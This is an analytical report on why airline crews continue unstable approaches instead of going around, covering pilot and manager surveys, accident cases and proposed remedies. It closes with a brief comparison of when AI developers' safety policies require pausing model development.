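|---|---|---|---|
| Went around | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Landed | 126 | 844 | 970 |
| Total | 143 | 857 | 1,000 |

Crews would go around in 12 percent of cases where one pilot prompted the other and 1.5 percent of cases where neither did. A prompt would make a go-around about eight times as likely, but crews would still land about seven times out of eight after hearing one. Silence is the more common problem, but speaking up would not be enough unless the other pilot also responded.

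The true effect of a prompt may be smaller than it appears. Somebody has to call "go around" before a crew does it, and some pilots may have counted that call as the prompt. People are also more likely to speak up on a worse approach, which the crew might have abandoned anyway. Neither problem affects the 13 percent of pilots who landed despite being prompted not to.

Many crews that landed had also discussed going around, but nobody pressed for it. Of the pilots randomly assigned to recall a landing, 46 percent said the crew had discussed a go-around, as did 41 percent of those who had only landed. So more than half of the crews apparently never raised the possibility, and the rest landed after discussing it.

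#### Deference to the captain

First officers may stay silent partly because they don't like to correct a captain. The survey evidence is mixed. Blajev and Curtis write that pilots who landed were more uncomfortable about challenging others and felt more inhibited by the authority structure than pilots who went around. But their published averages show almost no difference between the two groups in general willingness to challenge the crew (4.96 out of 6 for pilots who landed and 4.92 for those who went around) or in challenges to authority during the event (2.93 and 2.83).

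Behrend and Dehais tested this more directly in their Airbus simulator experiment. They paired each volunteer with a pilot of the other rank, whom they had told to stay neutral and not take the initiative. Captains called for a go-around significantly more often than first officers did when the volunteer was the pilot monitoring, but the difference was not significant when the volunteer was the pilot flying.

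Behrend and Dehais see this as a sign that first officers hesitate to question a captain who is flying. That is plausible, but captains also chose to go around more often overall, so part of the difference may come from their experience or their legal responsibility for the flight. Deference would be easier to identify if the same first officers had faced the same wind with another first officer flying.

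The pilots monitoring were also slower to decide, even though they had looked at the wind reading more. Below 200 feet, 23 percent of their glances were at the wind reading, compared with 6 percent for the pilots flying. They decided about 9 seconds after passing 200 feet, nearly 3 seconds later than the pilots flying. Video showed that most of them read out the wind's speed and direction before calling for a go-around. Behrend and Dehais suggest that the pilots monitoring wanted the pilot flying to draw the conclusion. At a normal descent rate, an aircraft descends about 35 feet in those 3 seconds.

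#### Calls that leave the decision open

Reading out a number is a natural way to warn a captain without seeming to give an order, but the captain still has to decide what the number means. A first officer who says "speed" may mean that the aircraft is slightly fast, that the approach is unstable or that the crew has to go around. If the captain answers "correcting", both pilots can feel they have done their job while the aircraft continues to descend.

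Many airlines' procedures make this worse by relying on what Blajev and Curtis call passive calls, which a pilot makes only after noticing a deviation. Silence from the pilot monitoring may mean that the approach is stable, or that the pilot missed the problem, judged it too small to mention or was afraid to speak. Pilots make active calls on every approach, so silence when a call is due means that something is wrong with the pilot.

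Blajev and Curtis point out two further weaknesses in the standard calls. Airlines usually tie these calls to the gate, so a crew may have no routine call about stability for the rest of the approach, although it can still go around. And in some airlines the pilot flying answers the call at the gate with "landing". The pilot has then announced a decision to land when the crew may still have to abandon the approach, and a first officer who speaks up later has to contradict it.

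Agreeing on a response beforehand can make it easier to go around. In one crew in the Airbus experiment, the pilot flying told the pilot monitoring before the approach that they would go around if the display showed more than 13 knots of tailwind. The pilot monitoring then only had to report a number, and both knew what they would do. Several pilots said that such an agreement had made the decision easier under time pressure. However, a crew can still agree on a bad threshold, as this one did by choosing a figure 3 knots above the aircraft's limit.

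### When captains ignored the calls

In three well-known accidents, the captain continued despite explicit warnings. On March 7, 2007, Garuda Indonesia Flight 200 approached Yogyakarta much too high and fast. The captain, who was flying, repeatedly asked for more flap. The first officer didn't extend it because the aircraft was too fast for that setting, but didn't tell the captain why. The ground proximity warning system sounded 15 times, and the first officer called for a go-around. The captain continued, and the Boeing 737 touched down at 221 knots, 87 knots faster than normal, with its flaps far short of the landing setting. It overran the runway and caught fire, killing 21 of the 140 people on board.

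Indonesian investigators concluded that the captain became fixated on landing and either did not hear the warnings or disregarded them. They also faulted the first officer for not taking control, even though the airline's procedures required it. The flap request shows a more ordinary failure, in which each pilot knew something the other needed to know but neither said it clearly.

At Mangalore on May 22, 2010, the first officer of Air India Express Flight 812 called for a go-around three times. The captain had slept for much of the flight from Dubai, and the crew had started their descent late. The Boeing 737 crossed the start of the runway at about 200 feet and more than 160 knots, when the targets were 50 feet and 144 knots. It touched down about 5,200 feet along the runway, which was about 8,000 feet long. The captain selected reverse thrust and then tried to take off again, but the aircraft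 went over the edge of the hilltop airport, killing 158 of the 166 people on board.

The Indian inquiry blamed the captain for continuing the approach and thought that grogginess after a long sleep had probably impaired his judgment. It also found that the first officer may not have taken over because the instructions on when he could start a go-around were unclear. He had recognized the problem and said so plainly, but had no dependable next step once the captain ignored him.

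The crew of Pakistan International Airlines Flight 8303 received warnings from outside the cockpit as well as inside it. As their Airbus A320 approached Karachi on May 22, 2020, far too high and fast, a controller twice advised them to break off the approach. They continued, disregarding alarms about speed, terrain and the landing gear, which they had lowered early but raised again before landing. They went around only after the aircraft had scraped along the runway on its engines. Both damaged engines failed within minutes, and the crash killed 97 of the 99 people on board and one person on the ground.

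Pakistani investigators cited the crew's disregard of procedures and of the controller's instructions, and poor teamwork in the cockpit. Going around was the right response to the approach, but the crew did it only after an event that had made it more dangerous than staying on the ground.

These cases are a selected sample, because investigators write long reports about ignored warnings only when the flight ends badly. By the estimate above, crews land after a prompt on about 126 of every 1,000 unstable approaches, and nearly all of those landings are uneventful. The accidents were also extreme. A captain who is 87 knots too fast and doesn't respond to 15 alarms may be in a very different state of mind from one who is 25 knots too fast and expects to slow down. Fixation convincingly explains what happened at Yogyakarta, but it may not explain most landings from unstable approaches.

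An event at Newark involved smaller deviations. On May 3, 2026, a United Airlines Boeing 767 arriving from Venice with 231 people on board struck a light pole on the New Jersey Turnpike just before landing on runway 29. Debris hit a truck and slightly injured its driver, and the aircraft was substantially damaged but landed safely, according to *Boeing 767 impact with NJ Turnpike light pole while landing at Newark* (2026), a page from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. WHCP (2026) reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that the crew had planned to land on a different runway and that the captain was flying too slow and too low.

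Callahan (2026) reported in *United jet struck Turnpike light pole while landing at Newark Airport* that the first officer recalled telling the captain "hey you are slow" and then "you are still slow and a little low" shortly before landing. Both times, the first officer described the state of the aircraft but did not ask for a go-around.

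## Why have airline managers not corrected the problem?

Airline managers write the go-around policy, receive the flight data and decide whether anyone talks to a crew that lands when it should have gone around. In a survey conducted for the Flight Safety Foundation, more than half of managers did not know how often their own pilots complied with the policy, and on average they felt little urgency about it. Many airlines were also working on a different goal, reducing the number of unstable approaches.

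### What managers knew

The Presage Group, which had also surveyed the pilots, sent survey invitations through the Foundation, IATA, the US trade group Airlines for America and several individual airlines. The survey site received 880 visits, but only 164 people finished. Presage wanted managers who could recommend or make changes to go-around policy, and 103 of the 164 qualified. It then added people responsible for day-to-day quality control of flight operations, which brought the sample to 128.

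The managers' survey had a completion rate of 19 percent, compared with 34 percent for the pilots' much longer survey. Blajev and Curtis treat the low rate as a first sign that managers were disengaged. In 2014, however, Curtis told a safety conference that the researchers attributed it to discomfort about the gap between the policy and the data, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. Discomfort implies that managers knew about the gap, whereas disengaged managers may never have looked. The rate may also be low because some visitors to the site were not airline managers.

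Presage asked managers about compliance across the industry, at their own airline, and as shown in their airline's flight data. The last row covers only the 116 managers (91 percent) whose airlines had flight data monitoring.

| Compliance rate | Said they knew it | Gave a figure | Average figure | Gave a figure below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 32% | 27% | 20% | 16% |
| Own airline | 45% | 42% | 34% | 15% |
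| Own airline, from flight data | – | 47% | 44% | 12% |

Most managers didn't know how often pilots across the industry go around after unstable approaches. More than half of those who gave a figure put it below 10 percent, which is roughly right. A few guesses as high as 80 percent pulled the average up to 20 percent, which makes the managers look worse informed than they were. Their answers about their own airlines are more worrying. More than half of the managers with flight data monitoring gave no rate from it, and of the 54 who did, about 24 put the rate at 50 percent or higher.

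Some of those high figures could be correct, since Presage did not check any of them against an airline's records. But some managers may have answered a different question. If 97 percent of an airline's approaches are stable, a manager might well call that 97 percent compliance.

The sample is small, and the managers chose to take part. Blajev and Curtis suspect that any bias favors people who care about the subject, in which case managers in general know even less than those surveyed. But airlines with unusually good compliance may also have been more willing to answer.

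### Why they were not alarmed

Managers rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), so 3.5 is neutral. Their average was 3.06 for feeling urgency about their company's go-around rates and 4.12 for satisfaction with compliance. Curtis put the dissatisfied minority at 31 percent.

Managers also liked the rule more than pilots did. They disagreed that their company's definition of a stable approach was too narrow (2.30) or that its go-around procedures were unrealistic (2.22). A manager who thinks the rule is sound and doesn't know that crews ignore it has no reason to change the rule or how the airline enforces it.

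Thirty-seven percent of managers disagreed with the statement that they debrief all crews that break the go-around policy. This may overstate the gap in follow-up, because the statement began "I debrief", and at a large airline debriefing may be someone else's job. But the 63 percent who agreed are hard to reconcile with the pilots' survey, in which those who had landed from an unstable approach reported little reaction from the company. Perhaps managers debrief every crew that the monitoring software flags, but the software misses many because it often ignores approaches that exceed only one limit.

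Blajev and Curtis think this setting also influences pilots, because if managers don't want to hear about a slightly unstable approach, a crew may reasonably conclude that it isn't worth a go-around. According to Premium on Safety (2020), Curtis later described managers' attitude as "unintended acceptance" and said pilots made their own decisions because they knew there was little oversight.

The number of cases may also discourage managers. AeroSafety World's *Normalization of Deviance* (2015) reports a calculation by Chris Sharber, a pilot and instructor at United Airlines, for an airline with 1,800 departures a day. At typical industry rates, its crews would land from about 52 unstable approaches a day, or 19,000 a year. If debriefing each crew took half an hour, the airline would need four or five full-time employees for the debriefings alone. A large airline could afford to hire them,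 but a manager could not fit the debriefings around other work.

### The managers who were worried

Presage statistically sorted the managers into two groups by their answers to 19 questions. One group, 35 percent of the managers, saw a high risk in their company's compliance rate, while the other 65 percent did not. The worried managers felt more urgency (4.20 against 2.41) and were less satisfied (3.00 against 4.72). They were also less likely to say they debriefed every noncompliant crew (3.16 against 4.19).

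Those gaps arise partly because the method groups people with similar answers, and it would have produced two groups from almost any sample. Differences on questions that Presage did not use to sort the managers are more informative. The worried managers were over four times as likely to say that their flight data showed a compliance rate below 10 percent. They also more often held jobs in which they could recommend policy changes but not make them.

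Blajev and Curtis infer that the managers with the most realistic view perhaps have little voice in their companies. One plausible reason is that junior staff work with the flight data every day while their superiors see summaries. Another is that managers with the power to change a policy may have already changed it and been satisfied with the result. Blajev and Curtis don't say how large the difference in authority was. In the whole sample, 44 percent could make changes themselves, and only 2 percent were directors or above.

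The survey's most direct question doesn't support their further claim that the more aware managers saw little will to change in their companies. These managers disagreed that there was "no real desire" to improve go-around rates (2.69), almost as firmly as the others did (2.41), and the difference was not significant. They were less comfortable than the others raising the subject with senior management, but their average of 4.57 was still well above neutral.

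Managers who know the rate seem more likely to worry about it. The 14 who reported a rate below 10 percent from their flight data rated urgency at 4.36, compared with 3.18 for the 40 who reported a higher rate. Blajev and Curtis call the second group "incorrect" and suggest that false beliefs made them complacent, but if some of those airlines did have high compliance, their managers had good reason to be calm. The comparison still suggests that some of the managers who could not give a rate would have been more concerned if they had looked it up.

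### Does "normalization of deviance" describe it?

Blajev and Curtis see in these results the elements of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Vaughan developed the idea while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The cause was a failure of the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Engineers studied the damage after each flight and tried to fix it, for instance with heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. Before the last launch, which took place at 36°F, the contractor's engineers advised against flying below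 53°F, but they did not have enough data to convince NASA's managers.

A presidential commission blamed managers who had apparently broken NASA's rules to stay on schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she at first expected to confirm this. But more than a year into her research, she examined three of the most controversial apparent violations and found that the managers had followed the rules. She concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct". In an excerpt from her book in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she writes that engineers and managers had together come to define the situation in a way that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

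Unstable approaches most resemble the shuttle launches in how good outcomes reassure people. Sharber compared the 24 shuttle launches that succeeded despite known leaks with the dozens of unstable approaches that a large airline lands without an accident each day. The CAA also warns that organizations, as well as crews, can mistake an uneventful landing for evidence that the safety margin was acceptable.

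The comparison is weaker in other ways. The people Vaughan studied followed their organization's rules and did not think they were doing anything deviant. Landing from an unstable approach is common, but it has not become fully acceptable even to the pilots who do it. They break a written rule, usually know that something is wrong, and often regret it.

Safety specialists often use the term more loosely, for any shortcut that becomes routine because nothing bad happens. *Reduction of Normalization of Deviation (NoD) Using a Socio-Technical Systems Approach* (Xu, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gulfstream business jet that overran a runway in Massachusetts in 2014 after its pilots tried to take off with the flight controls locked. They had skipped the full control check before 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs. Landing from unstable approaches fits this broader meaning well.

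Even the broader meaning implies a gradual decline, for which there is no good evidence. Compliance was already only 3 or 4 percent in the oldest measurements, and Sharber said in 2015 that the numbers had not changed much in 15 years. Crews may never have followed the rule. Airlines may have prohibited something that pilots already considered normal, in which case managers would have to establish a new habit rather than restore an old one.

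Vaughan's original account may describe the managers better than the pilots. When an airline sets its software to ignore approaches that exceed only one limit, someone decides, without breaking any rule, that those approaches don't need attention, even though the written policy still requires a go-around. The parallel is not exact, because NASA's engineers inspected the damage after every flight, whereas many airline managers had never looked at the compliance rate.

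Xu and colleagues, most of them at Boeing, tried to test a model in which each deviation that causes no accident makes the next one seem less risky. They examined how often aircraft at one airline touched down outside the intended part of the runway. The model predicted that such landings would become less common after several overruns had prompted the airline to act, then more common again as time passed without an accident. The landing data were consistent with this, but the researchers could not test the psychological half of the model because they had no data on how risky crews thought the landings were.

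### Preventing unstable approaches instead

Many managers would probably say that they were working on the problem by trying to prevent unstable approaches. Blajev and Curtis noticed that industry discussions of go-around compliance tended to drift toward ways of eliminating such approaches. That focus has produced some of the clearest improvements on record.

Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) reports that one airline reduced the unstable share of its jet approaches from 10.18 percent in late 2014 to 2.47 percent at the end of 2017. Another reduced its share from 1.45 to 0.5 percent. Both declines are large, though the two airlines probably defined "unstable" differently, since the first airline's starting rate was seven times the second's.

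Suppose that crews at the first airline went around from 3 percent of unstable approaches throughout. Landings from unstable approaches would then have fallen from about 9,870 to 2,400 per 100,000 approaches. To get the same result without preventing any unstable approaches, crews would have had to go around from 76 percent of them, making almost 7,800 go-arounds compared with about 74 under the prevention strategy. Since go-arounds carry risks of their own, prevention is the better way to get a reduction like this.

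It cannot solve the whole problem, however, because some causes are outside an airline's control. In the pilots' survey, a late clearance or poor directions from air traffic control played a part in 35 percent of the landings that the larger randomized group recalled. Sharber put the best airlines' unstable rate at about 1.5 percent. At that rate, an airline with 1,800 daily departures would still make almost 10,000 landings from unstable approaches a year.

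Preventing unstable approaches also does little to make crews go around when one happens anyway. After United revised its approach criteria and procedures in 2010, its unstable approaches fell by about 22 percent over four years, but Sharber said go-around compliance had improved only "a little bit". The remaining unstable approaches could also be the more dangerous ones, if training mainly eliminates small errors of speed or timing.

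Even preventing every unstable approach would not prevent the landing excursions that follow stable ones. Blajev and Curtis recommend both preventing unstable approaches and improving go-around decisions. This seems right, because an airline that measures only its unstable approaches can report steady progress while its crews continue to ignore the rule to go around.

### What regulators and auditors have done

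Regulators could pressure managers to pay attention, but they have mostly relied on advice. After the Resolute Bay accident, the TSB recommended in 2014 that Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, require airlines to monitor and reduce the number of unstable approaches that continue to a landing. Transport Canada instead issued an alert that encouraged airlines to do this through their existing safety systems, and within a year it considered the matter closed.

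The TSB disagreed, and for several years rated the response as only partly satisfactory. According to Canadian Underwriter, it was concerned that airlines without flight data monitoring would depend on crews to report their own unstable approaches. Transport Canada then reviewed what airlines were doing, and about 81 percent of them took part. Roughly a third of those, or only about 27 percent of all the airlines the recommendation covered, were using flight data or cockpit observers to evaluate unstable approaches.

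In March 2019, the TSB nevertheless judged the response fully satisfactory and closed the file. Its main evidence was the decline in unstable approaches at the two airlines above. The declines are so large that landings from unstable approaches almost certainly became rarer too, as the TSB had wanted, but they don't show whether crews had become more willing to go around. Transport Canada mentioned a major airline where go-arounds from unstable approaches had increased significantly each year, but gave no figures.

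Auditors could check compliance as well. An airline can have the written policy that IATA's audit standard requires and still have crews who rarely follow it. In 2014 Curtis called for IATA's and governments' audits to cover noncompliance, and the Flight Safety Foundation was still recommending this in 2017. That May, the Foundation presented its findings to a regional safety group of the International Civil Aviation Organization and asked the members only to review the report and send comments, according to its *Go Around Decision Making & Execution Project* (2017).

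The UK CAA has since gone further by using airlines' safety data to identify the recent rise in continued unstable approaches. Its 2026 notice lists actions the CAA expects airlines to take, but like the Canadian alert twelve years earlier, it leaves airlines to carry them out through their own safety management and training systems.

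## What raises the share of unstable approaches that end in a go-around?

Nobody has shown which measures work, because no airline, manufacturer or regulator seems to have published compliance rates from before and after adopting any one of them. The most promising option is probably to combine a rule that the pilot monitoring must call out whether the approach is stable, on every approach, with a rule that the pilot flying must go around when told to. Support for this combination comes from surveys, accident reports and expert opinion.

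| Measure | Obstacle it addresses | Best evidence that it raises compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alert | The crew misjudges the approach, or nobody speaks up | Expert recommendation; the seller's figures cover only installations |
| Fixed call on every approach | Silence, or vague calls | Expert recommendation, with some support from a pilot survey |
| Go-around order from either pilot | Deference to the captain | Expert recommendation, with some support from accident reports |
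| Compliance target | Managers' inattention | Expert recommendation; one unnamed airline tried it |
| Follow-up of every continued approach | Uneventful landings that teach the wrong lesson | The same airline, and a laboratory experiment on feedback |
| Practice from low heights | Unease about flying the maneuver | Expert recommendation; the pilot survey suggests a small effect |

### Automated alerts

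Blajev and Curtis want airlines to give priority to systems that monitor the approach and warn the crew. They think these "could be the single most effective way" to improve go-around decisions. With such a system, a busy crew doesn't have to judge whether a deviation is worth mentioning, and a first officer doesn't have to be the one who corrects the captain. (Honeywell and Airbus, which make such systems, are among the organizations they thank for help with the project.)

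Honeywell's version, SmartLanding, is extra software for the ground proximity warning computer that many airliners already carry. It checks the approach angle, speed and flap setting, and stays silent while the approach is within the airline's own limits, according to AIN's *SmartLanding software adds approach guidance EGPWS* (2009). Otherwise it gives spoken alerts from 450 feet, ending with "Unstable, Unstable" at 300 feet. The Airbus system compares the aircraft's energy with the length of runway available. If the runway is too short, it displays a warning from 400 feet and gives a spoken one from 200 feet, so a fast approach to a very long runway might not set it off.

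SmartLanding's alerts come after the 500-foot gate, so they back up the crew's own check rather than replace it. At 1,130 feet per minute, the fast, high aircraft in the earlier example would descend from 450 to 300 feet in eight seconds.

AIN's *Honeywell Expands Runway Safety Toolset with Surf-A* reported that, according to Honeywell executives, 20 to 25 percent of commercial aircraft use this kind of technology. Alaska Airlines adopted it early. Honeywell (2025) announced that Southwest had chosen SmartLanding and a companion product for runways, and HSE Review's *Southwest Airlines uses Honeywell tech for enhanced runway safety* (2025) reported that more than 700 Southwest aircraft had already been activated. These figures come from the seller and count installations, so they don't show what crews do when the alert sounds.

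Southwest could test whether the alerts lead to more go-arounds by comparing its flight data from the months before and after it switched the software on. If alerts made crews go around from even half of their unstable approaches, 100 such approaches would produce about 50 go-arounds instead of 3, a difference large enough to see without sophisticated statistics.

Crews have landed despite older cockpit warnings, which is a reason for caution about newer ones. On March 5, 2000, a Southwest Boeing 737 approached Burbank, California, after controllers had kept it high and fast. The first officer heard the "sink rate" and "pull up" warnings but believed the captain was correcting, according to Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 2*. The aircraft touched down at 182 knots and was a total loss, though everyone survived. The captain at Yogyakarta also continued through 15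 warnings.

Those warnings were about the ground, and a crew that can see the runway may dismiss them. "Unstable" refers directly to the airline's rule, so it is harder to dismiss. But it only describes the aircraft's state, so the airline's procedures have to specify what the crew should do.

### Calls that pilots make every time

Pilots make active calls on every approach, but passive calls only when they notice a deviation. The earlier example of an aircraft that reaches 500 feet at 160 knots with its flaps one step short illustrates the difference.

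With passive calls, the pilot monitoring might notice at 900 feet that the speed is high and say "speed". The pilot flying answers "correcting", and the pilot monitoring goes back to the checklist. At 500 feet the aircraft is still 25 knots above VREF, but the speed is falling and the pilot monitoring has already mentioned it. The procedure requires no call at that point, so neither pilot says the approach is unstable, and they land.

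With active calls, the pilot monitoring must say "1,000, not configured" at the first gate and either "stable" or "unstable" at 500 feet. The only permitted reply to "unstable" is "go-around", whereas "correcting" used to be acceptable.

The Foundation's 2017 proposal is gentler at 500 feet. The pilot flying replies only "Roger", and the pilot monitoring calls out the problem again every 50 or 100 feet until the crew fixes it. If the problem remains at 300 feet, the call becomes "go around". By then the pilot flying has heard, for example, "speed" several times, so the order should not surprise them. Martin Smith of the Presage Group argues that saying the aircraft is then in a "condition to go around", rather than just unstable, gives the crew "permission to act".

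Blajev and Curtis also recommend that the pilot who isn't responsible for the go-around decision make the calls, so that both pilots take part. Each call should state a fact rather than an opinion, and it should be short because the crew also has to listen to controllers. The calls should continue into the landing, with "end of zone" if the aircraft passes the touchdown area without touching down. An airline that has installed alerts can drop most of these calls.

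AIN's *The Psychology of an Unstable Approach* (2019), a column by the pilot and consultant Stuart Lau, also recommends active calls. During takeoff, crews are ready to stop until they reach a set speed, and Lau wants them to make an equally explicit "land/no-land" decision when landing. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a crew past that speed is committed to taking off, while a landing crew can still go around just above the runway. Firmly deciding at 500 feet to land could make a later go-around harder, which is why Blajev and Curtis prefer the reply "continue" to "landing".

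They also overstate how much of the problem mandatory calls could solve. They write that in most crews that landed, nobody decided to continue and "it just happened". But in their survey, 59 percent of the pilots randomly assigned to recall a landing said they had personally decided to continue. A mandatory call can interrupt a crew that is continuing without having decided to, but it is less likely to stop a pilot who has considered the approach and thinks it is fine.

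By the earlier estimate from the survey, crews go around from 12 percent of unstable approaches when someone prompts them and from 1.5 percent when nobody does. If a mandatory call worked as well as those prompts, the overall go-around rate would rise from 3 to roughly 12 percent. The real gain could be smaller, because a routine call is easier to ignore than a prompt from a worried colleague.

### An order the other pilot has to fly

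Most airlines already want either pilot to feel free to call for a go-around. A stricter rule would require the pilot flying to start one as soon as anyone calls for it and leave any argument for later. In the same estimate, 126 of every 1,000 unstable approaches ended in a landing even though someone had prompted a go-around. If all those prompts had been binding, go-arounds would have risen from 30 to 156 per 1,000 unstable approaches, or about 16 percent.

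With either measure alone, at least 84 percent of unstable approaches would still end in a landing. Together they could in principle turn nearly all of them into go-arounds, because the first officer would call every unstable approach and the captain would go around after every such call. This depends on first officers making honest calls, and they would have a new reason to call an unstable approach stable if they knew that doing otherwise would force the captain to go around.

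The review of 64 go-around events for Blajev and Curtis's project shows why the order to go around has to come early. Captains monitoring a first officer sometimes trusted the first officer to stabilize the approach in time, and took control late. First officers monitoring a captain made the same mistake, and some called for a go-around late or not at all. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend clear guidance on three stages of monitoring: noticing a problem, alerting the other pilot, and taking control. The first officers at Yogyakarta and Mangalore alerted their captains but did not take control.

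In its August 2026 notice, the UK CAA asks operators to define standard calls for a parameter that is deviating and for an approach that no longer meets the criteria, and to specify how the other pilot must respond to each. The CAA leaves final authority with the captain, so a first officer's order to go around could not be absolute. An airline could, however, let the captain overrule that order only by naming the hazard that makes going around more dangerous than landing.

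### Targets and follow-up

Unlike alerts and calls, which act on the crew, compliance targets are meant to act on managers. More than half of managers could not say how often their own pilots complied with go-around policy. Blajev and Curtis want each airline to measure its compliance rate, set a target and tell crews and managers how they are doing. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Curtis told a safety conference in 2014 that managers with a target will create the processes to meet it, but will otherwise manage something else.

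The main way to raise the share would be for the airline to contact the crew, without punishing anyone, after every unstable approach that ends in a landing. Pilots now usually hear nothing, and Smith and colleagues argue that crews take this silence to mean the risk is normal. A phone call would give the crew the negative feedback that the uneventful landing did not, and the airline would learn why they continued. The fire-fighting experiment is controlled evidence that feedback changes this kind of behavior, but its participants were not pilots and they received the feedback immediately.

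Follow-up depends on pilots accepting that the airline will use their flight data this way, so Blajev and Curtis recommend that managers agree on a process with pilots' associations where necessary. A large airline may also need several full-time employees to do the work.

In its notice, the CAA asks less of operators. It wants them to review why their crews continue unstable approaches, looking for causes such as late changes to the approach, pressure from controllers, fatigue or a culture in which going around feels exceptional. It then wants them to change procedures and training to suit what they find. It doesn't ask for compliance targets, alerting systems or contact with every crew.

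#### How a target can mislead

An airline can raise its reported go-around rate without any change in what its pilots do, by counting fewer approaches as unstable. US crews went around from 3 percent of unstable approaches and 16 percent of egregious ones, so an airline that stopped counting the milder cases could report a rate about five times higher.

The compliance rate can also fall while an airline becomes safer. Suppose an airline has 4,000 unstable approaches per 100,000 approaches, and 120 of them end in a go-around. It then prevents half of the unstable approaches, mainly the worst ones, from which crews were most likely to go around. If 40 go-arounds remain, the compliance rate drops from 3 to 2 percent, although landings from unstable approaches have fallen from 3,880 to 1,960. An airline with a target should publish both numbers and keep its definition of an unstable approach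 fixed.

Follow-up may also distort reporting, because pilots who expect a call about every continued approach may stop volunteering reports or learn to give acceptable reasons. The flight recorder would still capture the landing, but the airline would lose the pilot's explanation, which it cannot get from the data.

A high target also conflicts somewhat with what Curtis wants. He told the same conference that crews should not go around from every unstable approach, and that airlines should first revise their criteria so that very low-risk approaches no longer count as unstable. Under the present criteria, an airline that aimed for 100 percent would demand go-arounds he considers unnecessary.

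### The airlines that say they improved

Very little is public about how the unnamed airlines that reported nearly 100 percent compliance achieved it. The Foundation said in 2014 that some of its recommendations came from practices already in use at a few airlines working on the problem, but it didn't say whether these were the airlines with the high rates.

In slides from 2017, Blajev and Curtis describe "active oversight" by one unnamed airline from June 2013 to May 2015. The airline raised awareness of the problem, set compliance targets and investigated every unstable approach that pilots continued. This is the closest known test of targets and follow-up, but the project's final report doesn't give the airline's compliance rate before or after. Even those rates wouldn't show which of the three steps caused any change.

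The evidence from named airlines is less encouraging. In the clearest case, United's revised criteria and procedures did much more to prevent unstable approaches than to raise compliance with the go-around policy. This information comes from United itself, and airlines whose efforts failed have little reason to mention them.

### Practicing the go-around

Pilots often practice go-arounds from the missed approach point, the place on an instrument approach where a crew that can't see the runway has to climb away. They expect these go-arounds and have prepared for them. Real go-arounds are more varied. In the flight recordings for Blajev and Curtis's project, 40 percent began below 500 feet, 15 percent below 200 and 7 percent below 50.

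The CAA wants training to cover go-arounds with all engines working, from low heights and earlier points on the approach, with too much or too little energy, and in different configurations. Blajev and Curtis recommend similar training, with realistic surprise, typical landing weights and full power. A lightly loaded aircraft at full power climbs and accelerates quickly, and a crew that has practiced only with reduced power may not be ready for it.

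Training crews to fly go-arounds is worthwhile, but it probably won't change many decisions. The CAA hopes it will make crews more confident in flying them, yet pilots who had landed from an unstable approach were already as confident as those who had gone around. They may have been overconfident, since they rarely go around. They were also slightly more reluctant to take on the workload of a go-around, and practice might reduce that reluctance.

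The stronger argument for training is that the other measures will produce many more go-arounds if they succeed, with the hazards already described. AIN's *FSF study recommends new go-around SOPs* (2016) estimated that compliance would take 330 airline go-arounds a day. That can't be a worldwide figure, because the large airline in Sharber's calculation makes 52 landings from unstable approaches a day, and about six such airlines would account for all 330. Controllers would have to fit these aircraft back into the traffic, and some of the aircraft would divert. An airline should therefore improve its go-around training before it starts enforcing the rule, or at least at the same time.

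In the same recordings, crews went around on 0.35 percent of approaches at operators that seemed less likely to divert afterward, and on 0.20 percent at operators that seemed more likely to. Crews may hesitate to go around when they might then have to land at another airport, in which case carrying extra fuel would help. But the two groups of operators may differ in many other ways, and these figures cover go-arounds for any reason, not just unstable approaches.

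### What became of the 2017 trial

The Foundation's project committee wanted an operational trial of the new guidelines, but the Foundation seems to have published no results from one, and it isn't clear whether the trial took place. The Foundation's web page for the project has Blajev and Curtis's 2017 report, a podcast about it and articles from 2013 to early 2015. In 2020, Premium on Safety still described the 300-foot gate as a suggestion from the report.

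Campbell and colleagues mention that several airlines have nonetheless revised their criteria on the basis of their own risk assessments. In Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 3*, a business-jet pilot describes adapting the Foundation's proposed gates by going around at 1,000 feet if the aircraft was not configured, which is stricter than the proposal, but lowering the last gate from 300 feet to 200.

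The second change removes most of the safety margin. In Blajev and Curtis's worst case, an aircraft loses 200 feet before it starts to climb, so it would reach the ground first if the crew waited until the lower gate to go around. Two less pessimistic calculations in the same report give losses of about 100 and 64 feet. Smith and colleagues had warned in 2013 that lowering the gate without also making crews more alert could increase the risk.

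The FAA and NASA simulator experiments come closest to a controlled trial of the proposal. But they mainly tested how well pilots could land, so they can't show whether airline crews would obey a 300-foot gate more often than a 500-foot one.

A later study may produce some evidence about small jets. Aviation Week's *Checklist* describes a joint project by the Presage Group, the safety and training company Wyvern and an association of Citation jet owners and pilots. The study aims to raise go-around compliance and reduce unstable approaches. Presage and Wyvern both sell services in this area, so any improvement they report would need outside confirmation. The study also concerns pilots who fly alone, so it could not test the calls between two pilots or the duty to obey them.

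## Which halts have AI developers authorized in advance?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on when they would hold back an AI model. OpenAI's policy has the clearest instruction to stop development. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but since February 2026 it has required a delay only when its competitors are far behind or demonstrably careful. Google DeepMind's policy mainly restricts release.

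OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work at least four times in the second half of 2026. Outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate like the one for go-arounds, because they can't count how often the companies' rules called for a halt.

### Three policies

The documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). All three are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own.

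| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "highly capable" model, if competitors are in one of two situations | A "High" or "Critical" capability in a tracked area, such as cybersecurity | A "critical capability level", defined separately for each danger |
| What stops | Development and deployment, as needed | Release at High, further development at Critical | Release |
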